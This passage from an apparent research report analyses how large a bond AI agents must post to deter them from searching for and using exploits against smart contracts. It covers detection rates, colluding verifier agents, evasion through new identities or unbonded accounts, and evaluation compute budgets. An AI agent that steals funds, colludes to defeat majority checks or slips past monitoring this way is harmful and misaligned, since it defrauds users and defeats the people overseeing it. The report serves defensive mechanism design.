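If attackers never lose the bond when an attempt fails, live attempts are as hard to deter as a private search. Catching one failed attempt in ten cuts the necessary bond by 86%. Better monitoring can therefore greatly reduce the bond, but only if it detects failed attempts, which the basic alerting system in AISI's platform test didn't do.

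### Why the expected profit is the wrong size

A bond equal to the full search's expected profit, about $4,300 in this example, would be too small to deter an attacker who searches privately. That average includes the searches that find nothing, about half of the total. The attacker can wait until they have found an exploit, worth $10,000, before deciding whether to risk the bond. Even if δ is 100%, a $4,300 bond leaves the thief with $5,700. The search is also still worthwhile, with an expected profit of about $2,200 from up to 76 attempts.

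If an attacker risks losing the bond on every attempt, a $4,300 bond is far larger than necessary. That figure is the profit from a plan of up to 90 attempts, but the bond only has to outweigh the $190 that one attempt is worth.

The $4,300 would be the right size for a nonrefundable fee that the attacker had to pay before searching. A bond works like such a fee if the attacker is certain to lose the whole bond on the first attempt but may carry on afterwards. Otherwise, the two are quite different, because honest agents get a bond back.

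### Cheaper compute and better models

The cost of searching lowers the required bond by c/(qp). Cheaper attempts and greater skill both shrink this amount, so the bond required by the private-search condition rises towards V/δ.

| Attacker, with a $10,000 exploit | Bond against a private search | Bond if every attempt risks it |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $9,500/δ | $190/δ |
| Attempts cost $1 instead of $10 | $9,950/δ | $199/δ |
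| p is 40% instead of 4% | $9,950/δ | $1,990/δ |
| q is 100% and p is 90% | $9,989/δ | $8,990/δ |

If the attacker searches privately, a designer who uses V/δ without knowing the attacker's ability would set the bond about 5% higher than necessary in the original example. Ability matters more for small prizes. Deterring a $600 exploit would require a bond of only $100/δ against the original attacker, but $550/δ once attempts cost $1.

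If every attempt risks the bond, the bond needed to deter an attack rises almost in proportion to the attacker's skill. Accurate tests of that skill are therefore most useful for live systems with hidden code, where current tests are least reliable.

### What existing models leave out

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a blockchain system in which agents deposit a stake before taking on tasks. The stake must exceed the expected profit from cheating divided by the product of the chance of detection and the share of the stake forfeited on detection. For the most sensitive tasks, they assume a cheating agent could take the task's full value. With an 80.5% chance of detection and a third of the stake forfeited, a $100,000 task then needs a stake of $376,259. If the agent could take only 7.5% of the value, $28,219 would be enough.

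The 80.5% comes from assumptions about how agents behave, not from measurement. Three agents do the same work and a majority decides whether to accept it, so detection fails completely if two of them collude. If honest agents always miss the same problems, perhaps because they run on the same model, the required stake rises to $631,145. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that no stake can deter an attack that their checks can't detect, and that their prototype's default stakes deter only thefts worth less than about ten cents.

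Their formula for the cost of an attack with many agents includes compute only as a running cost, so in their model spending more doesn't make the attacker more likely to succeed. In Gatta and colleagues' model, the dishonest agent steals money it already handles, so it doesn't need to search for an exploit. They set the stake as a fraction of that money and calculate the level below which cheating can pay more than one period of honest work. Suppose an agent can steal 60% of the money it handles or earn a 2% fee, tying up the stake costs 1% of its value, and starting again under a new identity is free. The stake then has to be about 59% of the money handled. This calculation leaves out the value of a good reputation, which could make a smaller stake sufficient.

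Two other models do let the attacker choose how much to search or compute. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) studies public sources of random numbers that are deliberately slow to compute. The attacker decides at every moment whether to keep computing, based on the cost and the possible reward. The system is secure if, at the start, even the attacker's best strategy has no expected profit. The same test applies to deterring a private search for an exploit.

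Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a defender who moves first and an attacker who then chooses how hard to search for flaws. They look for the cheapest defence that makes the attacker give up, but their defender spends money on finding and repairing flaws instead of demanding a bond. In the terms used here, finding flaws before the attacker does lowers q. But q may never reach zero, because in their model a growing system can have an unrepaired flaw at every moment, even if the defender eventually repairs each one.

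None of these four models combines a bond with an AI attacker who can buy a higher chance of success. This gap matters little for a bond of V/δ, which would be the same for any attacker, but much more when each attempt risks the bond, because the required bond then depends on how high a chance of success the attacker can afford.

### Four ways to set a bond

| Basis for the bond | What the designer must know | How it fails | Cost to honest agents |
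|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score times value | One published score and the value at stake | The attacker retries or uses a better agent than the one tested | Low |
| Capability curve at an assumed budget, plus a margin | Success and cost at many budgets, for the best agent the attacker could use | A new model or scaffold puts the curve out of date | Moderate, and may change with each new test |
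| Total value within reach | The most the agent could take, and δ | The value grows, or one flaw opens several contracts | High |
| Limits on value, speed or attempts | How quickly thefts come to light, and what honest agents need to do | The attacker gets round the limit | A small bond, but delays and smaller transactions |

In the example, the benchmark-score method gives a bond of $200, slightly more than the $190 needed if the attacker is certain to lose the bond on every attempt. But if the attacker can search in private and δ is 80%, the bond has to be about 60 times larger.

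A capability curve improves the estimate of success by allowing for more or longer attempts, but multiplying that estimate by the value V still gives the wrong bond for a private search. The full search in the example succeeds 49% of the time, which would give a bond of about $4,900. Adding a 50% margin raises it to about $7,300, still well below the $11,875 needed at δ = 80%. For a private search, the curve is more useful for finding the lowest cost per success. If that cost is higher than V, the search is unprofitable and no bond is needed to deter it.

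The curve is most useful when every attempt risks the bond. The attacker then wants each attempt to have a good chance of success, and may spend much more on it than an evaluator would. In the earlier example, where the target is certain to be exploitable and the prize is $10,000, deterring a $100 attempt requires a bond of $2,400/δ, but a designer who had tested only $10 attempts would ask for $390/δ.

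Basing the bond on the **total value within reach** is safest when the attacker can search in private, because it doesn't depend on how capable the next model will be. It can also be very expensive. Ruan and Zhang estimate that locking up $376,259 for a day costs an honest agent about $52, assuming the money could otherwise earn 5% a year. That may be acceptable for a one-day task, but an agent that keeps that bond locked up all year would give up about $18,800 to handle $100,000.

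*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) simulates agents that post bonds to compensate people they harm, up to a maximum payment per claim. Raising the bond from half of that maximum to the full amount reduced uncompensated harm from 6,260 to 4,760 units, but larger bonds didn't reduce it further. From the smallest bond to the largest, the share in use fell from 67% to 3%. However, a bond large enough to compensate a victim may be too small to deter a thief. If the bond equals V and δ is 80%, the thief still keeps a fifth of V on average.

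Honest agents can also lose their bonds by mistake. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) considers operators who run AI models for others and may cheat. In its simulations, taking the whole stake after a failed audit made cheating unprofitable for every strategic attacker, but an honest operator also lost its whole stake when an audit was wrong. According to the paper, this is why deployed systems take only part of the stake.

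Taking only part of the bond doesn't protect wrongly accused agents if the designer enlarges the bond to keep the same deterrent. A third of Ruan and Zhang's $376,259 stake is about $124,000. Taking all of a $124,000 bond would deter the same theft and cost a wrongly accused agent the same amount, while tying up a third as much money. To protect honest agents without weakening the deterrent, the penalty has to depend on something that distinguishes them from cheats. The paper on verifiable inference tests penalties weighted by reputation, which did better than any other single part of its system.

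**Built-in limits.** A system can reduce V instead of increasing D. Suppose the savings club holds $1 million but pays out no more than $2,000 a day in total, and its members notice a theft and stop withdrawals within two days. A thief can take about $4,000, so a $5,000 bond is enough at δ = 80%. Without the limit, the bond would have to be $1.25 million. The limit has to apply to the whole club, because a thief could get around a limit on each account by opening many accounts. The limit also means that members would need 500 days to withdraw all their money.

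The limit also has to hold when the attacker finds a flaw. If the same faulty code controls both the balances and the limit, one exploit may compromise both. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* gives each agent a budget ceiling that depends on its tier, but leaves the design of the enforcement mechanism to future work.

Limiting attempts or making each one more expensive only helps if the attacker needs the live system. In the example, raising the cost of a live attempt from $10 to $200 would make it unprofitable even without a bond. *Security Without Detection* (2025) calculates that its method of imposing computing work and delays could cost an attacker between $1.10 and $312, depending on the price of computation, while costing the defender about half a cent. But a private search often produces an exploit that works in one attempt, and the paper says its method doesn't deter such exploits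 because it depends on the attacker needing repeated access.

### Should tests report results at many budgets?

Wei and colleagues argue that an assessment should cover what an attacker could do with a stated amount of compute, including changing the agent. One reason is that American liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications to their models. SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would also have covered models fine-tuned within a specified compute limit. Wei and colleagues chose a small budget of eight GPU-hours to show that even changes that need little compute matter.

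AISI argues that a single score doesn't show how much compute the agent had, which can make comparisons between models unfair and lead officials to underestimate risks. The difference can be large: AISI's estimated time horizon shifted from 2 to 14 hours. AISI also expects more people to be able to afford large compute budgets as prices fall. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord adds that someone who cares about only a few tasks can concentrate perhaps 100,000 times the usual amount of compute on them. He suggests that regulators could assume a significant compute budget when testing for dangerous capabilities. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers to account for the compute used to run a model.

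One could object that evaluators don't have to test unlimited budgets, because extra compute adds less and less. Ruiloba Portilla compared benchmark scores with the number of tokens used and found diminishing returns among models from every half-year he examined, with scores no longer improving beyond some number of tokens. Ord likewise says current techniques often reach a plateau that extra compute can't overcome. Measuring a given agent's performance up to that plateau would then be enough to bound its performance.

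Attackers also have finite budgets, and one who wants a profit won't plan to spend more than the exploit is worth on average. But a valuable exploit can pay for far more compute than evaluators use. In AISI's earlier cyber tests, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so $10,000 would buy about 1,000 runs.

Ruiloba Portilla's findings also show that a curve can quickly become outdated. In most of the periods he compared, newer models kept improving up to larger token budgets than older ones. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad AI benchmark falls by a factor of about 73 a year, or 27 under a different averaging method that leaves out an outlier. If the cost of an attempt in the original example fell by a factor of 73, the smallest prize worth searching for would fall from $500 to about $7. A designer who had exempted contracts below $500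 from the bond would have to reconsider within months.

His evidence is indirect because his trends combine the best-scoring models at each token budget instead of tracking one model across budgets, and they don't come from cyberattacks. Success on a particular exploit could plateau at a different budget. AISI wants to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result by checking whether a larger budget would still let a model solve harder tasks. It is also developing ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

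Using a curve is easiest to justify when each attempt risks the bond, because the designer then mainly needs to know how well one attempt can do. Evaluators can already afford to test this. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened network cost $168. No published curve covers a private search that combines thousands of runs with better tools and training, but a designer who uses V/δ doesn't have to predict the result of such a search.

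### When the conditions fail

Both conditions assume a risk-neutral attacker, who cares only about the average gain. A smaller expected loss than the formulas require would deter a cautious attacker, while a risk-seeking one might attack even if the bond meets the conditions. An operator who posts borrowed money and can avoid repaying it has less to lose than D. Because the bond belongs to the operator, it deters the agent only if the operator controls the agent or the agent acts to protect the money. An agent that attacks for some reason other than profit may ignore the bond.

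The designer also has to know V, which is difficult when the amount at risk changes. One exploit in Xiao and colleagues' scan could have earned more than seven times as much a few months earlier. A bond that rises and falls with the balance, like the stake in Gatta and colleagues' model, would handle such changes better than a fixed sum. Even the current value may not be fully visible. Xiong and colleagues note that the payments they can link to agents registered under the ERC-8004 standard give only a lower limit on the value at risk.

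One bond may also have to cover several thefts. If an agent can rob ten contracts before anyone reacts, it gains ten times as much but forfeits its bond only once, so V must be the total the agent could take before it loses access.

Forfeiture must also be enforceable. An agent must not be able to withdraw its bond before anyone notices the theft, so honest agents may have to leave theirs locked for some time after they stop work. Somebody has to establish which agent was responsible, and any doubt lowers δ.

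A thief may try to avoid the penalty by using several identities. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) proposes that splitting a stake among identities that behave the same way shouldn't change the total penalty. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar principle to insurance charges. In its example, an agent that issues $1,000 in refunds incurs a charge of at least $500, even if its operator splits the refunds among ten sessions or agents. This works only if the system knows that the same person controls them all.

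An agent could avoid losing its bond even more easily by finding an exploit and using it from a new account with no bond, since most public smart contracts accept transactions from anyone. Unless someone traces the theft back to the bonded agent, δ is zero and no bond is large enough to deter it. The savings club could prevent this by accepting withdrawals only from bonded accounts, as long as the exploit doesn't also bypass that rule.

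Finally, the attacker may gain something outside the system. *Privacy is Fungibility* (2026) adds such gains and their costs to the usual calculation of an attack's profit. A competitor might benefit from the damage, or a trader might have bet that a cryptocurrency's price would fall. In one attack on Ethereum, the attacker received 3.6 million tokens on a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic, worth about $2.2 million at the time. If an attacker gains U outside the system from an exploit, the bond must be at least (V + U)/δ, but the designer may not be able to find out U.
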